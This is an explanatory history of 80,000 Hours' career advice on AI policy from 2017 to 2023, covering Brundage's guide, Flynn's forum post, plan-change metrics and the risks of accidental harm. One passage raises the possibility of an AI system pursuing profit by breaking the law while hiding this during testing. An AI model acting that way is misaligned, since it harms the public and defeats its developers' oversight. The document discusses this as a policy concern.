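# 80,000 Hours' career guidance on AI policy and its revisions, 2017–2023

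## 80,000 Hours and AI policy as a career

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and it has recommended careers in AI policy since 2017. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2011, while deciding what to do with their own careers. According to 80,000 Hours, existing career advice did not try to compare paths by how much good they did, so the two began to work it out themselves and presented early ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience changed their plans, and several asked for an organisation. 80,000 Hours hired a full-time team in 2012. Its name is the approximate number of hours in a career, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

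80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. It also takes a longtermist view, giving great moral weight to future generations and therefore prioritising problems that could affect the whole long-run future, above all human extinction. That is why a careers service developed firm opinions about AI, which it has ranked as the top problem since 2016. It has a large influence within the movement. Its *Annual Review* for December 2018 cites a survey in which 25% of those who had joined effective altruism that year first heard of it through 80,000 Hours.

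80,000 Hours' main funder is Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The foundation made its first grant to 80,000 Hours in 2017 and supplied half of its funding that year. At the time, 80,000 Hours ran its own affairs but was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It became a separate legal entity in April 2025. Charity law bars it from recommending that people work for, or give to, particular parties or candidates.

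The advice reaches people through articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls, and in 2017 most of these led people to the calls. Articles made the case for a career and invited readers to apply for coaching. Staff picked the applicants they thought they could help most, spoke with each for 30 to 60 minutes, and introduced them to people in the field. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* gives figures for September, a typical month. About 163,000 people visited the site, about 3,000 of them spent five minutes or more on a page about a problem or a career, 225 applied for coaching, and staff coached 41. The podcast began that June with an episode on AI policy. The job board, also new, showed about ten vacancies at a time, and 80,000 Hours knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, though by the end of 2018 it had led to several placements. The team also hired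 a full-time AI policy specialist, Niel Bowerman.

### Choosing a problem, then a career

A reader who follows 80,000 Hours' method chooses a problem before choosing a job. Open Philanthropy first devised the framework for doing this, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a quantitative form of it. The aim is to estimate how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. Since nobody can estimate that directly, the framework splits it into three ratios:

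good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first ratio, scale, is how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours usually calls solvability, and is how much of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled. The third is neglectedness, which is high when few people or dollars are already devoted to the problem. 80,000 Hours scores each ratio logarithmically, with two extra points meaning ten times as much, so that it can add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios.

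Suppose that solving a hypothetical problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 10% (16 points), that 100 people work on it full time (8 points), and that doubling their effort would solve 1% of it (4 points). Another 100 people would then cut the risk by 0.1%, or 0.001% each, which is the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a total of 28 points.

80,000 Hours calls such totals extremely approximate and uses them only to compare one problem with another. Even the comparisons are easily skewed by how broadly each problem is defined, since a narrow problem ("combating malaria") will usually look better than the broad one that contains it ("global health"). Neglect counts in a problem's favour only where other people have bad reasons for staying away. Solvability is the hardest of the three to score. An established field like global health has past results to go on, but where a solution needs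 new methods, as it plainly did for AI policy in 2017, the score is usually a judgement call.

80,000 Hours considers personal fit last. It holds that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, so someone badly suited to the top-ranked problem may well do more good working on another.

Three terms recur in 80,000 Hours' advice on AI policy. Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials, reputation and money that let a person do more good later. A priority path is a career that 80,000 Hours ranked among those it most recommended. It drew up its first explicit list of priority paths in 2017, based on a survey of leaders in the effective altruism community, its own analysis of what was holding back work on its top problems, and its view of which careers it could most easily help people enter. AI safety policy and AI safety strategy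 were among the additions. A career review is a page that assesses one kind of career, covering its impact, the routes in, who is suited to it and what could go wrong.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours admitted in *Our mistakes*, its public record of its errors, that its career guide had led some committed readers into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. These jobs build career capital that is useful almost anywhere, but 80,000 Hours had come to think that most people who cared about its top problems should gain the narrower capital those problems needed, by entering a priority path directly or perhaps going to graduate school. A year later, the article giving the old advice was still online and still misrepresented the organisation's views. This matters for AI policy because much of the advice in that field is about what to do before one has any influence. A reader who followed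 the old advice could spend years building the wrong kind of career capital.

### Short-term and long-term AI policy

80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017. Miles Brundage wrote it while he was a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the largest risks to humanity's future. The guide defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage chose "societal" because companies and other bodies make policy as well as governments. AI strategy is the study of the large questions behind particular policies, such as whether a few actors or many should have advanced AI.

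Brundage then divided AI policy into short-term and long-term. Short-term policy covered issues society was already dealing with: liability for driverless cars, small-scale job losses, biased algorithms, and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covered issues that arise only or mainly with AI far more advanced than what existed at the time, such as accidents with systems at or above human level, or the instability between states that such systems might cause.

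Brundage put more weight on long-term issues because the stakes were larger and, by a rough estimate, less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with them. Short-term work still had advantages, since it gave people experience, some of its legal tools might carry over, and its problems were more certain to be real. Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", because advanced AI might arrive sooner than many expected and the worst economic effects might come later than the safety problems. "Long-term" therefore referred to a level of capability and only loosely to a date.

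People who wanted to work on the long-term half had few places to go. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines spent about $6.6 million in 2016, twice the 2015 total, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%. The only large strategy group was the Future of Humanity Institute, together with a partner centre. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, was much smaller, and a team at Yale was forming with little or no pay. The same survey found little public outreach, largely because organisations feared framing the issue badly. In the version now online, Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list of places for long-term research has eight entries, three of them AI developers: DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI.

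In the interview *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Brundage said that the field was still working out high-level principles and had nothing "super actionable" yet. Some of the thinking circulated only in private documents. Robert Wiblin, then 80,000 Hours' director of research, often met able people who wanted to contribute but could find hardly anyone hiring. Brundage advised them to search widely, work in a neighbouring area if necessary, and expect more openings later, since some of the organisations worth joining had not existed a year before.

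80,000 Hours was recommending a profession that barely existed. In 2018 it conceded that it may have put too much effort into writing about AI policy before the field's pioneers had clearly described the career path. Each attempt to publish had run into disagreements over how to describe the work.

### Counting plan changes

80,000 Hours measured its impact by counting "significant plan changes". It recorded one whenever someone reported switching paths because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 by its size and likely effect. A typical 1 was someone pledging a tenth of their income to charity, and a typical 10 was someone entering a priority path.

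The number of plan changes rated 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. (The 2018 review gives the 2016 figure as 16, apparently because staff had moved three cases into a new category worth 100.) The number with lower ratings fell slightly, so the total fell from 1,465 to 1,410. Technical AI safety was the largest group. The 2017 review describes five cases in AI policy and strategy. Two were people already in government who planned to move towards AI safety. The other three were at leading universities and had switched to the subject, and two of them had decided to take doctorates.

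The count is decent evidence that people were changing career paths and of which paths they chose, but it is weaker evidence of growth. From June 2017 the team worked only on changes rated 10, logged each one in the month it heard about it, and made a special effort to find them in two of the months. People reported such a change about two years, on average, after first using the site, so anything published in 2017 probably had little influence on most of the 50. The team roughly estimated that 30% had not yet passed a first milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme, and that only 40% had begun to have an impact.

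It is harder to say whether 80,000 Hours caused the moves. When Todd posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a reader named Jan raised the problem of replaceability. If several good candidates compete for a post, the gain from sending one more is only how much better that person is than the runner-up. Todd replied that the ratings already allowed for what would have happened otherwise, and that a survey of organisations short of talent had shown they valued extra staff highly even after allowing for replacement. Jan was not persuaded, and the objection seems strong for long-term AI policy, where hardly anyone was hiring. 80,000 Hours later decided to rely less on such survey figures.

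Credit for a career change is also hard to divide. In the appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours imagined a woman named Sally who changes career after one group has spent 49 hours helping her and a second group has spent one. Each group can claim the whole benefit if she needed both, and neither can claim any if either would have been enough. The organisation knew of no better rule than estimating what would have happened without it, and kept trying to do so.

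In 2019, Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the most valuable plan changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated by a factor of two 80,000 Hours' impact on the plan changes it tracked, and 80,000 Hours broadly accepted this. The tracking also undercounts plan changes, because many people never report back. By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 under a later system and estimated that the true number was nearer 2,000.

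These corrections don't show whether a career move did good in the end. After a call in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks, one person published biology research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might have laid the groundwork for dangerous technology. The good done by a career move is especially hard to judge in policy. Someone's move into government can be counted, but its value depends on what policies follow, perhaps decades later.

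### The texts, 2017–2023

80,000 Hours set out its advice on AI policy in a handful of texts and continues to edit the live pages, so some passages may have been written years after the date at the top. A July 2025 copy of Brundage's guide links American readers to an article titled "The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy", while a 2026 copy links them to "Working in US AI policy". The live version of the October 2018 article mentions FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. All but the second of the seven texts below came from 80,000 Hours.

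- **7 June 2017:** Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*.
- **September 2017:** Carrick Flynn's personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy, which Flynn, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- **October 2018:** an article on how people who try to do good can cause harm by accident.
- **January 2019:** Bowerman's case for building expertise to work on AI policy in the United States.
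- **Current in December 2021:** a short profile of long-term AI policy research and implementation as a career.
- **June 2023:** a full career review of AI governance and coordination.
- **July 2023:** a revised edition of the January 2019 article.

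## The 2017 guide: research first, advocacy later

When Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, 80,000 Hours already had a guide for people who wanted to do technical research on AI safety. Brundage thought policy was just as important and more neglected. He argued that even if researchers worked out how to control a very capable machine, bad policy could still lead to disaster, for instance through an arms race. Most existing work on AI policy dealt with more immediate issues, such as driverless cars and drones.

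He gave three reasons for wanting answers urgently. Policies could take a long time to implement. Some questions would be easier to settle while AI was still limited and few people had fixed opinions or interests at stake. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so a sudden advance was possible.

Much of the guide is a list of unanswered questions. Brundage asked whether AI would find holes in computer systems more cheaply and reliably than people could and, if so, whether governments should subsidise the defenders' computing power. He also asked whether limits on autonomous weapons would work or would push development underground. He worried that "broad-scope" systems would be very hard to predict because they could reason creatively over long periods. One with the goal of making money might break the law, and its developers might see no sign of this during testing. He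 wanted to know whether competing developers could agree beforehand on which deployments were risky and when it would be legitimate to go ahead.

In the podcast interview that accompanied the guide, Wiblin asked which questions mattered most, and Brundage singled out coordination on safety. A developer that stops to learn how its system behaves may fall behind rivals that keep adding computing power and data, so each has a reason to skimp on safety. Brundage did not want to ask developers to act wholly against their own interests. He sketched an arrangement in which only those who accepted safety monitoring and followed best practices would get the latest breakthroughs or computing power, though he said it was not fully worked out. He expected technical and political progress to help each other, because developers would agree more easily to less burdensome safety measures, and could better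 bear more burdensome ones once they had an agreement.

### Four roles, with advocacy behind research

Brundage divided careers in AI policy into four roles. Researchers analyse the strategic questions and propose or evaluate solutions. People working in government or industry gather views, negotiate over what is feasible and put policies into effect. Advocates draw attention to particular problems and to people with good solutions. Recruiters persuade people that the field matters, explain the options and introduce them to employers.

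He put research ahead of advocacy, though he did not rank all four. He wrote that analysing strategy and developing workable solutions probably had more long-term value at the time, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". He advised readers with research experience to consider research seriously, and added that advocacy might eventually be critical if the best solution needed the support of many parties. He then gave research and practice long sections of their own. For advocacy and recruitment, he referred readers to 80,000 Hours' profile on promoting effective altruism, which dealt with them only indirectly.

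80,000 Hours has since edited the live page, but Brundage's remarks to Wiblin that June make it likely that the first edition gave the same reasoning. He said that the field had no proposals ready for action. Asked whether governments should be preparing regulation, he was wary of rushing them into the lead on the longer-term issues, because they might come to treat AI as a matter of national security and intensify the race he hoped to avoid. He thought people who cared about the long term first had to come up with something more collaborative than speeding up American AI. The principles that experts had agreed on that year at a conference in Asilomar, California, were also hard to use. One opposed arms races, but Brundage admitted that it wasn't clear what any individual could do to stop such a race. Three months later, Carrick Flynn went further in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy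 and strategy*, arguing that much practical policy work had to wait until strategy research advanced.

The argument is sound up to a point, since advocates need something to advocate. But Brundage's own description of advocacy includes making people aware of a problem, which doesn't require a finished proposal. Advocates could also have lobbied for at least one proposal in 2017. Brundage told Wiblin that governments would clearly benefit from having AI experts on their own staff, and called this low-hanging fruit.

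Brundage's account of how technical AI safety grew is also slightly at odds with the ranking. He said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the talks and op-eds of the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew attention to the problem and gave it legitimacy. Research agendas and then jobs followed, so awareness seems to have come before detailed research. Brundage took a different lesson from this history. He thought AI policy was where AI safety had been a few years earlier, with a decent understanding of the problem but no concrete agenda, and that specific proposals, formal models and white papers should come next. If he was right that people in the field already understood the problem, more publicity would have added less than more research. It is less clear that legislators understood it.

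### Two ways to do harm

Fear of doing damage was a further reason for holding back. Brundage warned that people working on long-term policy could do more harm than good by mistake, and gave two examples. Someone could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a country an advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation. Someone could also discredit the field with poor analysis or sensational claims. He advised readers to be cautious and to talk their plans through with experts. (80,000 Hours published a fuller theory of accidental harm the following year.)

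Both examples describe careless advocacy, and he put no probability on either, so readers had to judge for themselves how much caution was enough. He was more relaxed in conversation. When Wiblin asked how seriously to take such worries, Brundage agreed that alarmists could discredit themselves or their cause, but he said the press would run "Terminator pictures" and people would dismiss AI safety whatever any newcomer did. He also saw a risk that someone with something to contribute would fail to help when it mattered. He recommended comparing one's beliefs with surveys of experts, staying modest about subjects one knew little about, and gaining confidence gradually.

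### A long wait for practitioners

Brundage called the people who put policies into effect practitioners. He considered their posts hugely influential but could not say which would matter most, because that depended on policies nobody had yet devised. He therefore advised them to build career capital and work gradually towards the most senior and relevant position they could reach. He thought more senior people in a government or a major AI company were more likely to have a say in policy as AI matured. Those without clear credentials in long-term issues might do best to spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience. He wrote that long-term practice would probably not become especially critical for years.

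Putting research first was consistent with the claim that the matter was urgent, because Brundage meant that finding answers was urgent. If a policy takes years to put into effect, researchers have to work it out years before anyone needs it, so the time pressure falls on them first. In the meantime, practitioners can get into a position to carry it out later.

The fit is weakest for sudden advances. If very capable AI had arrived early, someone a few years into a civil service career would have had little power and perhaps no good policy to apply. Brundage's partial answer was that people might rise very quickly in a field with so little talent. He urged them to apply for key roles as soon as these opened, so long as they had a back-up plan.

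Throughout the rest of his advice to practitioners, Brundage urged them to be opportunistic. They should be ready to enter or leave government when power changed hands, and to switch agencies as the political climate favoured one over another. Wiblin raised the risk that someone might rise in a congressional committee that turned out to have no say over AI. Brundage replied that no single job would trap anyone, because a person could leave a committee that was losing relevance and take their skills and political capital elsewhere.

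Brundage could not name the best place to work in Washington. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a report on AI in 2016 after four workshops with outside experts, but the new Trump administration had not yet nominated a director for the office, and the administration's plans for AI were unknown. Other places he listed included the National Security Council, the congressional committees that deal with science, the United Nations and the European Commission. He saw jobs in state and local government mainly as a way to gain experience, except in places such as California, whose example other governments might follow.

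Brundage also listed parts of the American defence and intelligence community, and he discussed military, intelligence and diplomatic posts at more length in the interview. He told Wiblin that these posts could be worth taking, preferably in policy or strategy and some way up the hierarchy, but that he would not recommend them to everyone. He saw particular value in learning about arms control, which people in AI safety and policy knew little about. Both men acknowledged that a newcomer to these enormous bureaucracies might never be in a position to affect anything to do with AI. Wiblin suggested that even then, the person would learn how the system worked and whom to talk to, and could use that knowledge from outside.

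### What to study and where to start

Brundage wanted people to know something of many disciplines and have deep expertise in at least one. They needed some knowledge of AI to tell hype from reality. Political scientists had already studied nuclear arms races and international cyber-conflict, which he saw as analogous. Lawyers knew which tools could influence how companies develop and use AI. Economics was essential for thinking about the future of work, and its game theory might help with coordination between rivals. He thought the field had too few experts in national security. He also thought philosophy, sociology, psychology and media studies were useful. An undergraduate might combine computer science with political science, public policy or economics.

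He suggested reading about three AI papers a week, with the goal of being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even if one could never write a novel paper. He was especially keen on AI researchers moving into policy, since few people there had a strong technical background. But he told Wiblin that people could contribute without any particular level of technical knowledge. Someone who wanted to understand what AI could do for authoritarian states, for example, could start by reading what scholars had written about surveillance and coercion.

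Brundage thought the only way to learn how policy is made was to work in or near a government or a company. People inside knew who mattered, which subjects were not open to discussion and how to influence decisions, and little of this was in books. He suggested internships in the White House, Congress, federal agencies, companies' policy divisions, or advocacy groups that deal with government. He included advocacy groups as places to train even though he ranked advocacy itself behind research.

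He recommended that Americans with recent doctorates apply for the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which place scientists in Congress and the executive branch. He told Wiblin that he had heard good things about them, but that fellows might not be placed where AI policy was being decided. He suggested that people in Britain work for a member of parliament or join the Civil Service Fast Stream, a programme for graduates. Political campaigns also taught useful skills, such as speech writing and coalition building. He thought a strategy job at a large technology firm would be very useful too, even if it did not involve AI at first.

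He offered his reading list, which ranged from a White House report to AI textbooks, as a rough test of interest. He thought that finding all of it boring was probably a bad sign.

### Beckstead's test

Nick Beckstead proposed a more demanding test in an appendix to the guide. Beckstead was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' main funder, where he also made grants for AI research. 80,000 Hours asked him whether a smart person could make progress on AI strategy alone or had to join a team. He thought working alone was plausible, because the field was still undeveloped, but only for someone highly self-directed. Such a person could reasonably spend 50 to 500 hours (just over a week to about three months of full-time work) finding out whether they could make progress.

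Beckstead most wanted people to tackle three subjects. The first was how to deploy broad-scope AI safely. The second was several plausible ways in which transformative AI might come about, and how companies, governments and researchers could realistically respond to each. The third was a good set of milestones for tracking progress towards transformative AI, with a probability of reaching each within 5, 10 and 15 years. The project most likely to impress him was a paper that gave a clear and comprehensive overview of one of these subjects, or explained a smaller part of it particularly well or with a new insight.

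When asked for advice that others would not give, he again suggested trying to work on such a question independently for a few months, with a grant if money was the obstacle. He added that people working alone should still talk to as many serious thinkers on the subject as they could. He knew few academics who supervised doctoral students in the area, and his best suggestion was Allan Dafoe, who studied the global politics of AI.

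The test suited a field with few employers because it required few resources, did not depend on a vacancy, and left the person with work to show. But it was a test only for researchers. When 80,000 Hours asked about office politics, Beckstead said that skill at it was likely to be very important for practitioners and less so for researchers. Writing a paper alone does not teach that skill, and the guide contains no comparable trial for future officials or advocates.

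### Brundage's own career to 2026

Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington, including at the US Department of Energy, before moving to AI because it seemed more neglected. He was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University when he wrote the guide. He then spent more than six years at OpenAI. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he began there as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. The teams he led started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and published research on regulation.

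In April 2024, in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy*, Brundage (2024) called his old advice document, apparently the 2017 guide, "basically obsolete" because the field had changed so fast. Many of the employers and government jobs of 2024 had not existed a few years earlier, so he told readers not to plan around one dream job. He advised them to build general skills and a portfolio of work and to take experience where they could find it, which is close to what he had told practitioners in 2017. He also described written work as something like the currency of the field, which fits Beckstead's test.

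Brundage's view of advocacy changed more. In 2017 he had put it second because there was too little to promote, but by 2024 that reason only partly applied. When he left OpenAI that October, he planned to do both research and advocacy at a nonprofit. He still thought that many proposals were bad or too vague, especially those on international competition, but he thought there were now some good ones, and that some of these lacked only awareness or political will. For example, he wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly, and to do the same for the Bureau of Industry and Security so that the government would have some idea where advanced AI chips went after export.

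He had also changed his mind about urgency. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists that forecasting AI progress was not necessarily the best use of their time, since many policies made sense whatever the exact timeline. By 2024 he believed that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent, so somebody had to explain credibly why it was. He thought someone independent of the industry could do this better, because people often dismissed the industry's own claims as hype.

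In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes independent audits of the safety and security of the most capable AI systems. It launched in January 2026. His *The Launch of AVERI* listed "policy and advocacy" as one strand of its work, alongside research on auditing standards and tools. He was interested in government procurement rules that require audits and in legal protection for auditors who report findings unwelcome to companies.

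The idea resembles the arrangement Brundage had sketched for Wiblin in 2017, in which developers would accept monitoring because they benefited from it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage expected pressure from businesses that buy AI models, insurers and investors, as well as from regulation or international agreements. A paper he wrote with more than 30 others set out four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support a treaty.

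AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million two-year budget by its launch, partly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That $7.5 million was more than the whole AI safety field spent in 2016, by AI Impacts' count.

By September 2026 there were also plenty of proposals and enacted laws to argue for or against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals in the United States. In an April interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of laws already enacted in California and New York.

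Brundage's path from research through a company to advocacy matches the order in which the guide expected the work to become important. But his is only one career, and he had better odds than newcomers because he already held a research post at one of the few institutions in the field when he wrote the guide. In 2024 he had the impression that the field was short of senior researchers who could work on their own and train others, while many applicants competed for each junior job.

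## Two arguments for holding back, 2017 and 2018

Brundage had put advocacy second because there was so little to advocate. Carrick Flynn made a fuller case for waiting in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, posted on 27 September 2017. Flynn recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme. He had joined about two years earlier as an office manager on a three-week contract. He said he was writing for himself, not the institute, and might well change his mind.

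80,000 Hours did not publish the post but was closely connected to it. Flynn referred readers to Brundage's guide for advice on how to prepare, and Brundage was one of twelve people he thanked for comments on drafts. Someone from 80,000 Hours praised the post in the comments and invited readers to apply for coaching. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", but the label doesn't specify what Flynn came to disagree with.

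### Tangled questions

Flynn's argument began with the questions AI strategists faced, such as whether the world would be safer if one actor had advanced AI or several did, how openly researchers should publish, and what starts and slows arms races. These questions were huge, nobody had settled the basic concepts, and the answers depended on one another. For instance, whether to publish openly depends partly on who is racing whom.

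He coined the term "disentanglement research" for sorting out such questions. A good disentangler turns a vague problem into several clearer ones that ordinary researchers can study. Ben Garfinkel, who read a draft, offered an example. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly the level of 2017 to far beyond human ability at nearly everything. People with different views of this struggled to explain them to each other because terms such as "AGI" were so vague. Garfinkel wrote that a good list of scenarios would at least let people say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Jade Leung, who also read the draft, had more modest products in mind, such as a model of one part of the subject that named its components and showed how they affected each other.

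Flynn expected disentanglers to produce clear questions first. Other researchers would then answer them, and the answers would point to policies. Only then could large numbers of people work on implementing those policies. He compared those people to framers, who can't start on a house until the foundation is finished.

But hardly anyone could do the first job. Flynn had tried and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He thought it took a separate aptitude, and that the only good sign someone had it was that they had already done the work. He suggested that readers pick a complicated question, try to make progress and send in anything that went well, much as Beckstead had suggested in the 2017 guide. His best advice on how to do it was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

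Several commenters found this unhelpful. One wanted three examples and a list of open questions before deciding whether to try. Another pointed out that Flynn had told readers the work was vital but that they probably couldn't do it, and proposed a one- or two-page essay test that anyone could take. Someone who appears to be Flynn replied that the nearest existing discipline was good analytic philosophy, and also named Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics. In June 2019 someone was still asking on the Forum how to define the term.

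A commenter with experience of medicine raised a more serious doubt: if ten smart effective altruists drew up hypotheses about how the medical establishment works, someone with years in the field could refute most of them in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are at least as complicated, so researchers might lack experience inside them rather than conceptual skill. If that is right, Flynn had the order of research and policy work partly backwards, and people who went into government early would be contributing to the research as well as waiting for it. His advice to them would hardly change, but the case for keeping policy work on hold would be weaker.

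### Why early laws worried Flynn

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to do nothing, since people often act on their best guess and correct it later. Flynn needed two further claims to justify holding back.

One argument for holding back was that even the direction of a good policy was unknown. Flynn asked whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. In an endnote, he said he had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that antitrust law, government regulation and wide public attention to AI's problems might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these positions firmly, and Flynn found them all counterintuitive. But if they were even possibly right, well-meaning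 reformers could not rely on their usual instincts.

The other argument was about lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Flynn said that it is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law that people recently lobbied for and won, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. So he wanted people to wait "until the overall strategic picture is clear" and then push hard for whatever looked best.

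Flynn reported "a wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should act or propose concrete policies prematurely. He recruited people in AI strategy, so he was well placed to know what they thought. But he cited no survey, and the people he knew best belonged to a small circle of organisations that already worked together.

He thought there were only three or perhaps four recommendations robust enough to make to governments:

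- fund safety research;
- commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone);
- avoid arms races;
- more tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, open to any country and based somewhere geopolitically neutral.

One reviewer warned that even this short list might be controversial. Brundage had doubts about the fourth item, because a big new project could leak information and make the subject more political. Governments could instead give money and computing hardware to existing developers that allowed inspection, though he saw drawbacks to this too. He thought no detailed proposal was likely to be robust yet. A commenter liked the joint research idea but had found almost nothing written about it, and concluded that it was really a subject for research.

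The endnotes also record that reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left to answer, how far the answers would go towards good policy, and whether it was better to answer them or to keep clarifying the vaguer ones. This matters to the whole argument because more people could have been useful straight away if there were more well-defined questions. Leung noticed a related gap between Flynn's categories of strategy research and implementation, which left out research on which laws or agreements could deliver a given strategy. Some of that research can start before anyone has chosen the strategy.

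The exceptions also allow more advocacy than Flynn recommended. A campaign for public funding of safety research would have met his standard in 2017. He recommended lobbying as a career that builds useful skills but didn't suggest that anyone start lobbying for the things on his list.

### Preparing to mobilise

Flynn concluded that most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly. He repeatedly told them not to be discouraged. He advised them to study, build career capital, stay in touch with the community and aim for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, even if they were unlikely to get one. He considered party politics, work on a politician's staff, public relations and policy jobs at technology companies good preparation.

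Some people could be useful at once. Flynn wanted experts on Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting and law, and experienced managers, because the organisations were too small to absorb new researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations jobs to fill within months. (One reviewer advised against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior operations jobs in the hope of moving into research, as Flynn himself more or less had.)

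Flynn wanted everyone else ready because, if the tangled questions took long to resolve and AI advanced quickly, a large number of skilled people might have only a very narrow window in which to act together. Anyone who began training when the window opened would miss it, so people needed to be in good positions beforehand to respond at short notice. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary.

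### Fragile fields

Wiblin and Lempel (2018), in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, gave a second argument for caution, which applied to many fields besides AI. 80,000 Hours had always told people to look for important, neglected problems. The drawback, according to the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *New article*, is that setting back an important cause does a lot of damage, and the first few people in a neglected field have an outsized influence on its reputation, on who joins later, and on early decisions that may be hard to undo.

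The announcement already mentioned six ways of doing harm, so that part of the structure is original. The FTX example is a later addition, and some of the seven safeguards may be too. An extract on Giving Compass, a website for donors, preserves an older passage advising people in especially complicated areas that they might need "five years or more" of experience before leading a risky project. The current version replaces this figure with "longer".

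The article calls a field fragile if accidents there are likely to do lasting damage. A field may be fragile because it has no settled reputation or direction, because nobody can tell whether they are succeeding, or because there is no expert consensus and outsiders judge the subject by the people in it. A field is also more fragile if it has opponents who could exploit a mistake or if it involves sensitive information. Less obviously, unexpected success makes a field more fragile too, because a random shock is more likely to make things worse when they are going better than anyone had reason to expect.

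By these standards global health is fairly safe, because it is huge, respected and often measurable. 80,000 Hours considers work on extinction risk more dangerous and writes that policy and strategy for transformative AI "might be the very riskiest that we recommend". This is because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and one of the main goals is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict. 80,000 Hours still had this judgement on its site in August 2026. The first two reasons have weakened more than the last two, since it is harder to call AI policy an illegitimate subject once states have passed laws on it.

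### Six ways to do harm and seven safeguards

The most obvious way to do harm is to attempt something difficult without the necessary skill or judgement. A newcomer who learns that some technology could be turned into a weapon may try to raise the alarm so that politicians act, and so alert people who would like such a weapon. Newcomers also underestimate how much damage quarrels do. The article's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in 1847 that doctors saved patients' lives by washing their hands. After a string of miscommunications and political fights, his hospital demoted him, his colleagues stopped washing their hands, and thousands died before later researchers proved him right.

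A second danger is that one person's failure can hurt the reputation of everyone else in the field. The collapse of FTX damaged the causes that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he wanted to help. Smaller failures can also do harm. Someone who pitches a half-formed idea to every likely donor may make those donors less willing to meet the next person, and a mediocre paper in a young field may put off a promising student who reads it first.

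80,000 Hours illustrated lock-in with its own history. Early on, it promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It wasn't confident that this was the best path, but the idea brought easy publicity. Years later, after the organisation had said several times that most people should not earn to give, many still thought this was its top recommendation. First impressions last because most people pay attention only once, journalists draw on earlier coverage, and a group tends to attract people who agree with what it first stood for.

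The other three kinds of harm are harder to see. A project can take money, staff and attention from a better one. It can deter others from working on a problem because they hear that someone is already handling it, even if the project then fades away. And every new person in a field makes coordination harder for those already there.

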